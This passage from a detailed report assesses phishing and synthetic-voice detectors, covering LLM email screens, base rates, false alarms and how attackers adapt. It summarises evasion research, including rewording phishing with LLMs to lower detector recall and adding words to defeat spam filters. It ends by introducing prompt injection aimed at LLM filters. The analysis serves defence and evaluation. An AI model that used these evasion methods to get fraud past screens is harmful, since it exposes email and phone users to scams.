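An LLM can screen email without training on labeled examples. The operator writes a prompt describing the task, and software adds the email and sometimes other context, such as the age of the sender's domain. The software then extracts a verdict from the model's text reply. In principle, an LLM can recognize a trick that no earlier attack used, such as the request for gift card details that BEC-Guard missed. It also reads whatever the attacker has written, which may include instructions aimed at the model.

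*JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026) compared three LLMs (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Llama 4 Maverick) with Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns only a label and a confidence value. The LLMs received a typical prompt asking for a label (phishing or legitimate), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason.

An operator might want to set a threshold on the model's stated confidence. That works as intended only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the emails it rates as 90% likely to be phishing really are phishing. In this comparison, the stated probabilities differed from the actual share of phishing by an average of 16 percentage points for Jev and 22 for Llama. The team also calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for phishing, 0 for legitimate). Lower is better, and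 answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25. Jev scored 0.17 and Llama 0.23, so Llama's confidence was only slightly more informative than a constant answer.

Good calibration on a test set would not carry over to an inbox, where phishing is much rarer. If half of the test emails are phishing, a well-calibrated confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. At a base rate of one in 50,000, an email with the same likelihood ratio has about a one in 2,600 chance of being phishing. A model that states its confidence to two decimal places also has at most 101 possible scores, so thousands of emails in a million may share the highest one, and no threshold can separate them.

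### No false alarms among 18 legitimate emails

The most favorable result comes from Heiding and colleagues, who tested LLMs as detectors alongside their experiment on automated spear phishing. In a test of 381 emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, detected 97.25% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms.

Only 18 of those emails were legitimate, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study. The model caught 353 of the 363 phishing emails, which is enough to place its recall on emails like these between about 95% and 98.5%. But a detector that wrongly flags one legitimate email in 20 would have a 40% chance of raising no false alarms among 18. At 95% confidence, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 15%, or about 150,000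 false alarms per million legitimate emails.

The team also found that models caught more phishing when the prompt asked whether an email was suspicious instead of asking about its intention. They report that this did not increase false positives, and they recommend it. However, the larger test included so few legitimate emails that it could easily have missed a substantial increase. A later experiment with many more legitimate emails, described below, found that security-minded instructions can greatly increase false positives.

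### A comparison without message bodies

Malik and colleagues used a much more even mix of emails, 740 phishing and 760 legitimate. The four models had recall between 92% and 98% and precision between 65% and 71%. Jev did best on both measures.

Jev's recall of 97.97% means that it caught 725 of the 740 phishing emails. Those made up 71.43% of its alarms, so it raised 1,015 alarms in total, 290 of them false. Jev therefore flagged 290 of the 760 legitimate emails, a false-positive rate of 38%. By the same calculation, the model with the lowest precision flagged about half of them.

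Jev's likelihood ratio is 98% ÷ 38%, or about 2.6. At a base rate of one in 50,000, only one alarm in about 19,500 would be correct. Its 71% precision in the test depends almost entirely on half of the test emails being phishing.

These results probably understate what LLMs can do, because the models never saw the text of the emails and so could not notice a strange request in it. They received only the sender's address, the subject line, the length, an urgency score, a count of spelling errors, and whether the email had a link or an attachment. The emails came from a public dataset with no explanation of how its creator assigned the labels, so some of the apparent errors may be labeling mistakes.

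The comparison is more informative about cost. Screening a million emails would cost about $15 with Jev and between about $30 and $102 with the LLMs. Full messages would cost more to process, but for many companies the false alarms would be a bigger obstacle than the price.

### Phishing written by LLMs

Detectors that do well on older phishing may do worse on phishing written by an LLM. *SoK* tested ten detectors, five from academic research and five from industry, on both kinds. It scored them by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Nine scored lower on the datasets of LLM-written text. SecureNet, the best detector on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The exception, Email Agent, rose from 0.22 to 0.27, which is still poor.

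MCC counts errors on both phishing and benign mail, so a lower score can mean more missed phishing, more false alarms, or both. The researchers' analysis of persuasion tactics gives a reason to expect both. They scored each text for 21 pairs of tactics, such as an appeal to authority combined with friendliness. In human-written text, every pair scored higher in phishing than in benign messages. In LLM-written text, only two pairs did, and 12 scored slightly higher in benign messages. LLMs apparently use the same tactics in ordinary messages, so a detector that relies on these tactics has much less evidence for telling phishing from benign mail.

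The human-written and LLM-written datasets differed in other ways, so AI authorship may explain only part of the drop. The main comparison also used only the text of each message. When the researchers added email headers, the industrial detector they examined did significantly better, which fits the earlier evidence that sender history matters more than wording.

### How instructions change the errors

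In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested how much an LLM's errors depend on its system prompt, the instructions an operator gives the model before it sees any email. Eleven models acted as email agents and decided whether to follow or block the link in each of 2,000 emails. Half were phishing emails with real malicious links. An LLM wrote the text of every email.

The table shows the average results for six general prompts. The last column is calculated from the other two.

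| System prompt | Phishing missed | Legitimate emails blocked | Likelihood ratio of a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% | 1.6 |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% | 2.3 |
| Trust the context | 37% | 32% | 2.0 |
| Helpful | 40% | 36% | 1.7 |
| Minimal instructions | 43% | 23% | 2.5 |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% | 1.7 |

The security-first prompt worked much like a lower threshold, producing the fewest missed attacks and the most false alarms. The false-positive rates are especially bad because the legitimate emails were easy to recognize. Litvak's design excluded urgent language and requests for credentials or account verification from these emails, though all of these appear in some honest mail.

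The choice of model also mattered. Averaged over the six prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 95% of phishing but blocked 81% of legitimate emails, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 58% and blocked 10%. GPT-4o-mini missed from under 1% to 97% of phishing, depending on the prompt. A detection rate for "an LLM" therefore means little unless the reader knows which model and prompt produced it.

More specific instructions worked much better at first. Litvak told the models to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of phishing emails and blocked 3.8% of legitimate ones. With a version that added a warning about deceptive content, Gemini 3 Flash caught 88% of phishing emails and blocked 0.7% of legitimate ones.

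But in 98.4% of the test's legitimate emails, the links matched the sender's domain. In real mail, colleagues share documents through outside services, and calendar invitations link to video-call providers. When Litvak tried the domain-matching prompt on 100 legitimate emails with mismatched domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%. If a fifth of a company's legitimate emails had links to other domains, GPT-4o-mini's overall false-positive rate would be about 17%.

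A fraudster can also pass the check by using one registered domain for both the sender's address and the link. On average, models caught 43% of 73 such emails with the domain-matching prompt, compared with 81% with the minimal prompt. The domain-matching prompt had led them to ignore other warning signs. Litvak then told the models that they could block an email even if the domains matched. GPT-4o-mini caught 77% of these emails, up from 30%, and blocked 8% of legitimate emails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 99% with the same prompt but blocked 52% of legitimate emails.

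Better instructions cannot give a model facts that the email doesn't contain. GPT-4o-mini described one attacker's domain as "established", although it could not look up the domain's age or owner. Litvak concludes that LLM screens probably need outside evidence, such as registration records or a list of known senders.

### Adding the user's past mail

*User-Centric Phishing Detection* (Al Barwani, Amara Korba and Anwar, 2026) tests a system that supplies some of this evidence. For each new email, the system finds the five most similar legitimate emails in the user's past mail and adds them to the prompt, along with reputation reports on the sender's domain and any links. The team tested four openly available LLMs on 250 phishing and 250 legitimate emails.

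| Model | False-positive rate without context | False-positive rate with context | Recall without context | Recall with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 12% | 4% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22% | 6% | 100% | 98% |
| Mistral Saba | 35.6% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40% | 32% | 100% | 100% |

The added context cut false alarms by about two thirds or more for three of the models and by a fifth for the smallest, with almost no loss of recall. A newsletter may look suspicious on its own but harmless next to five similar ones the user received earlier.

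The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from past mail and how much from the reputation reports. The task may also have been easier because the legitimate emails came from the users' own mailboxes, while the phishing came from public collections and security feeds. Past mail would therefore tend to resemble the legitimate test emails, but a spear phisher would try to imitate the user's normal correspondence. If a criminal had taken over the supplier's account and written to the accounts clerk, her past mail could even make the message look safer.

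Even if taken at face value, a false-positive rate of 4% means about 40,000 false alarms per million legitimate emails. If one email in 50,000 is fraudulent, only about one alarm in 2,000 would be correct.

### Reviewing mail that already looks suspicious

The same LLM can be much more useful as a second stage. Of every million emails, BEC-Guard's sender check passed only 181 to the next stage, and 21 of those (11.7%) were fraudulent. The table applies published error rates to both base rates.

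| Screen | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct alarms, all mail (1 in 50,000) | Correct alarms, suspicious queue (11.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, without message bodies | 98% | 38% | 1 in 19,500 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Scout with added context | 98% | 4% | 1 in 2,000 | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with its best tuned prompt | 88% | 0.7% | 1 in 400 | 94% |

The queue is also small enough for slower and more expensive checks. A system that reviews 181 emails instead of a million can use a stronger model, look up each domain's registration and search the company's records for the supplier's usual bank details.

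The percentages in the last column are probably too high, because the legitimate emails in the queue are the ones that looked odd. If Llama 4 Scout wrongly flagged 30% of them instead of 4%, it would raise about 48 false alarms for 21 true ones, and precision would drop to 30%. Checking outside records would help the model avoid repeating the first stage's mistakes.

Emails that employees report as suspicious form another such queue, and Microsoft offers an LLM agent that sorts them. None of the studies above tested such an agent on reported emails. Malik and colleagues suggest passing uncertain cases to an LLM but did not try it. The benefit can still be estimated with assumed numbers.

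Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 100 are phishing, and an analyst would normally read them all. With Llama 4 Scout's error rates, the LLM would pass 134 to the analyst, 98 of them phishing, and close the other 866 as harmless. With Gemma 2 9B's perfect recall and 32% false-positive rate, it would pass on 388, which still saves the analyst 61% of the reading. That false-positive rate would be far too high for screening all mail, but here a false alarm only sends the analyst an email she would have read anyway.

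Missed phishing is the more serious error in this queue. In the first case, the LLM would close two correct reports, and coworkers who received the same emails might still fall for them. The company can check for this by having the analyst read a random sample of closed reports. If she reads 300 and finds no phishing, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the share of phishing among closed reports, or about nine of the 866. That limit is still loose, but reading 300 reports is feasible.

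## How well do synthetic-voice detectors work on real calls?

The most accurate synthetic-voice detectors wrongly flagged roughly 0.2% to 3% of genuine recordings in 2026 tests. At those rates, most of their alarms in a call center would still be false, because almost every caller is genuine. The detectors' performance on real calls is less certain, because a bank or phone company rarely knows which of its callers were synthetic.

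### From sound to score

Developers train a detector on large collections of real and synthetic speech. The detector turns each recording into numbers, such as the strength of each frequency from moment to moment, and learns which patterns speech generators leave behind. People can't hear many of these patterns. The South Korean phone company LG Uplus, for example, looks for abnormal high frequencies that arise during synthesis, according to Asia Business Daily's *Free AI Phishing Blocker*. The US company Pindrop estimates what vocal tract could have produced a sound. A Pindrop manager says in NPR's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio* that one fraudster's voice would have required a seven-foot neck.

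LG Uplus's detector needs about five seconds of speech during a live call, according to Asia Business Daily's *Catching Voice Phishing in Just 5 Seconds... LG Uplus Commercializes 'Anti-DeepVoice'*. *Liveness Detection for Audio Deepfake and Voice Clone Detection*, a submission to the US Federal Trade Commission, describes a system that scores every two seconds of audio and compares each score with a threshold.

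A detector that scores a call repeatedly has more chances to raise a false alarm. Five minutes of speech contain 150 two-second chunks. If each chunk had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, and a single flag raised an alarm, 14% of genuine calls would set one off. The real figure would be lower because errors on the same voice tend to repeat, and a system can also average its scores over the call. Still, a false-positive rate measured on short clips may differ a lot from the rate per call.

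The threshold matters as much for voice as it does for email. NPR submitted 84 clips, about half of them cloned, to a service called AI Voice Detector. The company first counted any score of 60% or more as AI, which gave the wrong answer for 20 clips. It later labeled scores between 20% and 80% inconclusive, which reduced the errors to five but left 32 clips unclassified.

### Phone lines, noise and short clips

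A traditional phone line carries 8,000 sound samples per second, which preserves only frequencies below 4,000 hertz. Any trace of synthesis above that limit is lost before the call arrives. Compression removes more detail, and noise suppression alters the sound further.

Compression alone does not necessarily make a detector inaccurate. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's detector, ARCAS, on ASVspoof 5, a public collection of real and synthetic speech released for a 2024 research challenge. ARCAS correctly classified 99.99% of uncompressed recordings, 99.96% after the compression used on older mobile networks, and 99.79% after the kind used for low-bandwidth internet calls.

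Genuine speech is a harder problem when it has gone through processing that resembles synthesis. Some newer compression methods rebuild the voice at the receiving end with a neural network like those in many speech generators. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applied seven such methods to existing test sets and found that detection became much worse. The most fragile detectors were trained on compressed real speech in place of fakes, so they learned to treat traces of compression as signs of synthesis. *What Counts as Real?* (Satish, Lameris and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with software that restores poor recordings or changes the quality of a voice. Detectors often mistook the processed real speech for synthetic, according to a summary by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute.

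Background sound and language also affect accuracy. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on clips, mostly from social media, that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. Even after further training on similar clips, the detectors' accuracy was about 8% lower with background noise, 18% lower with music and 7% lower for languages other than English.

In one multilingual test, ARCAS wrongly flagged 22.3% of genuine Polish recordings but 0.4% of English ones. Accents could cause similar differences, although these tests group speakers by language, not accent. Some of a bank's customers could therefore face a much higher false-positive rate than the average.

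Very short answers may give a detector too little to score. In *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, a test by the voice-AI evaluation company Podonos, Reality Defender's detector rejected clips under 1.5 seconds, which made up 17.2% of the total. Playing a fake through a loudspeaker also hides traces of synthesis. ARCAS caught 99.8% of fakes in their original digital form but only 57.6% after they were played aloud and re-recorded. A fraudster who holds a phone up to a laptop would create similar conditions.

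### Matching a caller to a voiceprint

Some banks store a voiceprint, a numerical summary of how a customer sounds, and compare each caller with it. This check, called speaker verification or voice biometrics, estimates whether the caller sounds like the customer. A synthetic-voice detector estimates whether a machine produced the sound. A good clone of the customer's voice can pass the voiceprint check. An impostor using his own voice should fail that check but would not trigger the detector.

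Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, measured how much cloned voices weaken speaker verification. Their system had an error rate of about 5% when distinguishing a speaker from other real people, and a much higher rate when the impostors used synthetic speech.

In July 2025, the Korean phone company KT added a feature that uses voiceprints to compare callers with recordings of known voice-phishing offenders, according to Financial News' *Detecting Altered Voices with AI* (2025). The same update added a separate check for synthetic voices.

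### Equal error rate

Researchers usually summarize a voice detector's accuracy by its equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine recordings flagged equals the share of fakes missed. At that threshold, a detector with an EER of 1% flags 1% of genuine recordings and misses 1% of fakes.

If one call in 1,800 were synthetic, a detector with an EER of 1% would raise about 18 false alarms for every synthetic call it caught at the equal-error threshold. A call center would usually want a stricter threshold, but the EER does not show how many fakes the detector would then miss.

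Two of ARCAS's results show how much an EER can leave out. Its EER was 8.5% on EchoFake, which includes replayed recordings, and 8.4% on HQ-MPSD, which includes genuine recordings with synthetic words spliced in. The table shows the results at the detector's default threshold.

| Test set | EER | False-positive rate | Recall | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoFake | 8.5% | 0.35% | 79% | 225 |
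| HQ-MPSD | 8.4% | 5.5% | 84% | 15 |

The EERs are almost the same, but an alarm on EchoFake is about 15 times stronger evidence. A buyer who saw only the EERs would expect similar results from both.

Wang and colleagues replaced the EER with a cost formula as the main measure for detectors in ASVspoof 5. They assumed that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine speaker. That gives:

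cost = miss rate + 1.9 × false-positive rate

The 1.9 comes from treating a false alarm as one-tenth as serious as a missed fake, then multiplying by the ratio of genuine to fake recordings, 95/5. With one fake in 1,800 calls, the same calculation would give a weight of about 180. The new measure includes a base rate, but the assumed 5% is still far higher than a call center is likely to see.

The challenge also showed that a detector can rank recordings well without having a usable threshold. The winner of the category that allowed outside training data had an EER of 2.59%. But it would have missed every fake at the threshold set by the cost formula, because its scores were on a different scale.

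### From laboratory speech to current voice clones

AASIST, an openly available detector, has appeared in several generations of tests. The table compares its results with the best reported ones. An area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

| Test | Recordings | AASIST | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | Studio speech and older synthesis methods | AUC 1.00 | AUC 1.00 |
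| ASVspoof 5 | Volunteers' audiobook recordings and newer methods | EER 29% | EER 2.59% in 2024, 0.14% in 2026 |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Suspicious clips from social media and users' uploads | AUC 0.43 | AUC 0.93, accuracy 89% |
| Podonos, 2026 | Current commercial voice clones | Accuracy 48% | Accuracy 98%, later 99.9% |

AASIST was almost perfect in 2019 conditions but no better than guessing on material from 2024 and 2026. Even after training on ASVspoof 5's own data, it had a 29% EER on that challenge. Chandra and colleagues tested two other open detectors, whose AUC fell from 0.99 or more to 0.53 and 0.58.

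Commercial detectors have improved quickly. ARCAS made 521 errors on the 680,774 recordings in ASVspoof 5, and Selvarajan and colleagues list four rivals with equal error rates between 0.38% and 0.79%. The company that makes ARCAS ran the test itself and says it did not tune the detector for any particular test. However, the recordings are public and two years old, so criminals may now use generators that are harder to detect.

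Results on social media are worse. On ML-ITW, a collection of clips in 14 languages from seven platforms, ARCAS had an EER of 11%. It missed 21% of the fakes and flagged 4.3% of the genuine clips. The next-best detector had an EER of 28%. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, the best commercial detector's precision, recall and accuracy imply a false-positive rate of roughly 7%. Some labels in that collection depended on commercial detectors agreeing that a clip was fake, which probably inflates the commercial detectors' scores.

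Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* tested 16 detectors on 4,524 English clips, about half real and half made with current commercial tools. Four commercial products were more than 95% accurate. None of the nine openly available models exceeded 63%, and one flagged every clip. In a later edition, 13 of 28 systems exceeded 95%, and ARCAS scored highest at 99.93%, or about three errors. Podonos keeps the correct labels private but publishes the clips, so a determined company could label them by ear and tune its product to them.

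A detector that raised no false alarms on this benchmark's roughly 2,260 genuine clips could still have a false-positive rate of up to 0.13% by the rule of three, or about 2,300 false alarms in 1.7 million calls.

Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* that detector tests contain too little variety of genuine speech. This may be the most serious gap for a call center, because nearly all of its errors will be genuine callers flagged as fake. None of the collections in the table consists of customers' phone calls. *RTCFake* (Xue, Yi and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer, with about 600 hours of speech, much of it sent through real calling and conferencing platforms such as Zoom.

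### 1.7 million calls at a bank

In the deployment mentioned earlier, Reality Defender's detector identified about 960 synthetic calls among more than 1.7 million at a global bank in 2024. The deployment covered the bank's US and Latin American operations, and about 600 frontline employees received alerts in real time. These figures come from the vendor's own case study, *How a Global Bank Defends Contact Centers Against Deepfake Threats*, which doesn't name the bank or give the number of confirmed cases, false alarms or missed synthetic calls.

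The true number of synthetic calls could therefore be higher or lower than 960. If 960 was the total number of alarms, the false-positive rate was at most about 0.06%, but a threshold strict enough for that rate might also have missed many synthetic calls.

Podonos found a much higher false-positive rate for Reality Defender, 53.7%. At that rate, the detector would have flagged more than 900,000 of the bank's calls. The bank may have used a stricter threshold or another version of the product, or the 960 may be what remained after analysts reviewed the alarms. Podonos also tested isolated clips, while a detector on a live call can use much more speech.

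The bank's call volume is still useful for a worked example. Suppose exactly 960 of the 1.7 million calls were synthetic and the detector had the error rates Podonos found for Aurigin AI, a 1.5% false-positive rate and 5% of fakes missed. It would raise 912 true alarms (95% of 960) and about 25,500 false ones (1.5% of 1,699,040), so one alarm in 29 would be correct. Each of the 600 employees would see about 44 alarms a year, one or two of them true.

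The table repeats the calculation for other products. The first four rows use error rates from Podonos, and the last uses ARCAS's results on ASVspoof 5.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Fakes missed | False alarms | True alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurigin AI | 1.5% | 5.0% | 25,500 | 912 | 3.5% |
| Resemble AI | 2.5% | 1.4% | 42,500 | 947 | 2.2% |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% | 105,300 | 924 | 0.9% |
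| Corsound AI | 1.0% | 23.1% | 17,000 | 738 | 4.2% |
| ARCAS | 0.16% | 0.06% | 2,700 | 959 | 26% |

Resemble AI ranked first in that edition of the benchmark and Corsound AI fifth, but Corsound AI would have nearly twice the precision at the bank. Accuracy on a test that is half fake gives missed fakes and false alarms equal weight, but false alarms dominate when synthetic calls are rare. Corsound AI would also miss 222 of the 960 synthetic calls, so the better choice depends on how much a missed call costs.

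The 26% figure for ARCAS depends on phone customers being as easy to classify as people reading audiobooks. At the 4.3% false-positive rate it had on social media, ARCAS would raise about 72,000 false alarms. Even a true alarm would show only that the voice was synthetic, and the caller could be an AI assistant acting for a real customer.

### Scam detection on phones

Several phone-based systems screen what a caller says instead of how the voice was made. Mobile World Live's *KT trials voice phishing detection* describes KT software that transcribes calls and uses a small language model to find statements related to financial fraud. SK Telecom's system looks for suspicious keywords and conversation patterns. According to Financial News, it skips saved contacts and registered business numbers, which should raise the base rate of fraud among the calls it analyzes. Google's Scam Detection feature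 for Pixel phones also looks for conversation patterns typical of scams.

Unlike a synthetic-voice detector, a conversation detector can catch a scammer who speaks in his own voice, but it needs the caller to say something suspicious first. It also makes different mistakes. KT acknowledged false alarms on ordinary calls about bills and debt collection, according to Asia Business Daily.

KT says its service screened more than 46.8 million calls in 2025 and prevented about 3,000 scams, or one per 15,600 calls. Star News Korea (2026) reports that the service's accuracy rose from 90.3% in the first quarter to 97.2% in the fourth. This is very unlikely to be the share of all calls classified correctly, because a 2.8% error rate would mean 1.3 million mistakes in a year's calls.

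The first figure, 90.3%, appears to be closer to precision. KT based it on 1,528 calls that triggered a warning in the service's first two months. Of these, 392 (26%) came from numbers on a police blacklist or involved callers posing as police or prosecutors. The 90.3% must therefore also include about 990 calls that KT judged to be scams on other grounds. If KT's judgments were right, precision was far higher than in the bank example. Neither figure shows how many scams the service missed.

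LG Uplus runs a true synthetic-voice detector on customers' phones. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, describes the detector in its case study *device vishing and anti-deepvoice protection* as part of ixi-O, a call app that analyzes live calls and warns the customer with a voice and visual alert. Star News Korea reports that the app also analyzes conversation patterns.

### How well do people do?

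Human listeners are much less accurate than the best detectors, and they may be raising more false alarms than they used to. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game. Each clip had a 50% chance of being real, and the fakes came from 138 speech systems.

| | 2021 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes recognized | 72.9% | 71.2% |
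| Real voices wrongly called fake | 27.3% | 35.9% |
| Likelihood ratio of a "fake" judgment | 2.7 | 2.0 |

A machine detector that judged the same clips in 2026 was 94.5% accurate. People recognized only 61.3% of fakes from commercial tools, which are easy for criminals to obtain. Practice helped a little, with accuracy at 67% in players' first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15, but improvement stopped after about 20 rounds.

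Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown more skeptical of real speech. But differences between the recordings may explain part of the change. The earlier study used ASVspoof 2019, whose real speech came from a studio, while the newer one included audiobook recordings by volunteers and clips from the internet. Poor sound quality could make a genuine voice seem artificial.

Recognizing a particular person's voice is a separate task. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) played pairs of clips to 304 people without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said they heard the same person about 80% of the time. They rarely said this about two different people with similar voices. A second group of 300, who knew that some clips were synthetic, correctly identified 60.8%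 of clones and 67.4% of real voices.

Clones are not always this convincing. In *VIPBench* (Tang, 2026), listeners compared recordings of public figures with text-to-speech clones and judged them to be different people in 41% of responses. Clone quality and familiarity with the speaker may both matter. A clerk who has spoken to her supplier's finance manager for years might notice something that a stranger would miss.

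Scam scripts don't seem to make the task easier. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 people 16 short scam calls, half spoken by humans and half by AI. Listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most labeled five of the eight human recordings as AI. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI versions also contained. The study used only two human speakers and two AI voices, so the result may reflect those voices.

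If the bank's employees had the same error rates as the players in the 2026 game, they would suspect about 610,000 genuine callers and miss 276 of the 960 synthetic ones. Employees who don't expect fakes would probably suspect far fewer callers and miss more of the synthetic ones. Having an employee listen to the call is also a poor way to check a detector's alarm. In the Aurigin AI example, if the employee also thought the voice sounded fake, the chance that it was synthetic would rise only from 3.5% to about 7%, assuming the employee's errors were independent of the detector's.

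## What happens when attackers adapt to the detector?

A detector's recall tends to fall after deployment, because attackers can see which of their messages get through and send more like them. When researchers used an LLM to reword phishing emails in 2024, the share that Gmail missed rose from 2% to as much as 20%, although some newer LLM screens have lost little or no recall. An operator who lowers the threshold to catch the missed fraud can get a hundred times as many false alarms.

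### Why recall changes

Suppose fraudsters write in two styles, and a screen catches 99% of style A but only 60% of style B. If 90% of fraudulent emails are in style A, recall is 95%. If the fraudsters notice that style B gets more replies and use it for 90% of their emails, recall drops to 64%, even though the screen and the two styles are the same as before.

Attackers can adapt to a filter without knowing how it works. They learn that a message arrived when someone clicks or replies, and they can send test messages to their own accounts. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* presents efficient methods for learning enough about a simple spam filter to evade it. Barracuda found reworded copies of messages in real spam, which suggests that attackers already compare versions, much as marketers do.

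Attackers can change more than their wording. *Adversarial classification* (2018) gives the example of fraudsters who learn that one huge transaction attracts attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones.

### The effect on alarms

In this example, a screen with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of one in 50,000 checks a million emails, 20 of them fraudulent. The table shows what happens if attackers adapt and recall falls to 50%.

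| | Fraud caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before attackers adapt | 18 of 20 | 20 | 47% |
| After, with the same threshold | 10 of 20 | 20 | 33% |
| After, with the threshold lowered to restore recall | 18 of 20 | about 2,360 | 0.8% |

With the threshold unchanged, the number of false alarms stays the same because legitimate senders have not changed anything. Precision falls only moderately, so an operator who tracks precision alone might not notice that missed fraud has risen from two emails to ten.

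Restoring recall adds far more false alarms. The last row assumes that the scores of legitimate and fraudulent emails follow bell curves of equal width, and that adaptation moved the fraudulent curve closer to the legitimate one. Lowering the original threshold by 1.28 standard deviations, enough to catch 18 frauds again, raises the false-positive rate from 0.002% to 0.24%. Real scores may follow other curves, which would change the size of this increase.

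### Adversarial classification

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a sender. The filter gave each word a weight based on how much more often it appeared in spam than in legitimate mail, and flagged an email if the total weight of its words was above a threshold.

In the game, the sender knows the weights and looks for the easiest changes that bring an email's total below the threshold. The sender makes those changes only if getting through is worth the effort. In response, an improved filter takes each email that looks legitimate, works out which spam emails the sender could have disguised to look like it, and counts them as evidence that the email is spam.

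The team tested this on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails from a linguistics mailing list. In one scenario the sender could add up to 20 words, and in another replace up to 20 words with synonyms.

| Filter and sender | Spam missed (of 481) | False alarms (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Improved filter, added words | 93 | 0 |
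| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Improved filter, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Adding words completely defeated the ordinary filter, but a version designed to anticipate this trick matched the filter's original performance. A real operator could not expect to recover as much, because the improved filter was built with exact information about which changes the sender could make and what each would cost.

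The researchers also let the two sides keep taking turns in the added-words scenario, and neither settled on a fixed strategy. After the sender added certain innocent words to a lot of spam, the retrained filter treated those words as signs of spam. The sender then stopped using them, the next retraining made them look innocent again, and the sender went back to them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

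Newer filters can fail in the same way. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) trained two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, to recognize spam. They missed about 1% of the spam in one dataset, but all of it in the most successful attacks that added words.

### Phishing emails reworded by LLMs

An LLM can rewrite a whole message while keeping its request. In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o reword old phishing emails in two ways, once with instructions alone and once with examples as well. The table shows the recall of six of the detectors they tested. The percentages come from the study's counts because its printed recall figures mix legitimate and phishing emails.

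| Detector | Phishing emails | Original | Reworded from instructions | Reworded with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 600 | 98% | 93% | 81% |
| Proofpoint | 600 | 99% | 92% | 84% |
| SpamAssassin | 600 | 96% | 91% | 78% |
| Naive Bayes (word weights) | 600 | 95% | 86% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 400 | 99% | 92% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 400 | 97% | 86% | 69% |

Recall fell for every detector, but by how much depended on the emails. On a separate set of 400 scam emails, mostly offers of large sums of money, Gmail's recall fell from 99% to 88% when the emails were reworded with instructions alone, and to 87% when they were reworded with examples. Proofpoint still caught 94% of the emails reworded with examples.

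A later test had more mixed results. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested three LLMs on reworded versions of 189 phishing emails that all three had recognized in their original form. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 24 of the reworded emails (12.7%), GPT-4o missed eight (4.2%) and Grok-3 missed none.

Grok-3 caught the most reworded phishing of the three models, but it also raised the most false alarms. On 170 ordinary English emails, its false-positive rate was 24%, compared with 10% for GPT-4o and 2.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models rank in the same order on both measures, possibly because those that flag more mail have lower thresholds, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

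Some newer models seem to cope with rewording. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) used an LLM to turn 3,300 real emails into 19,800 variants with different lengths and company names. Qwen-2.5-72B classified the variants less accurately than the originals, while Gemini-3.1-Pro's accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to two percentage points.

A detector's performance also depends on how the messages are reworded. *SoK* reworded the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways. The detector ScamLLM had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.57 after simple synonym replacement, but only 0.01, barely better than chance, after freer rewriting by an LLM. SpamAssassin's score rose from 0.23 to 0.42 between the same two methods. Testing a detector on one rewording method is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle another.

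None of these experiments measured whether people still fell for the reworded emails. Removing the urgency from a message may help it get past a filter but also give the reader less reason to act.

### Instructions aimed at an LLM filter

An attacker can include instructions in an email that tell an LLM filter to classify it as safe. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in material that a model processes.

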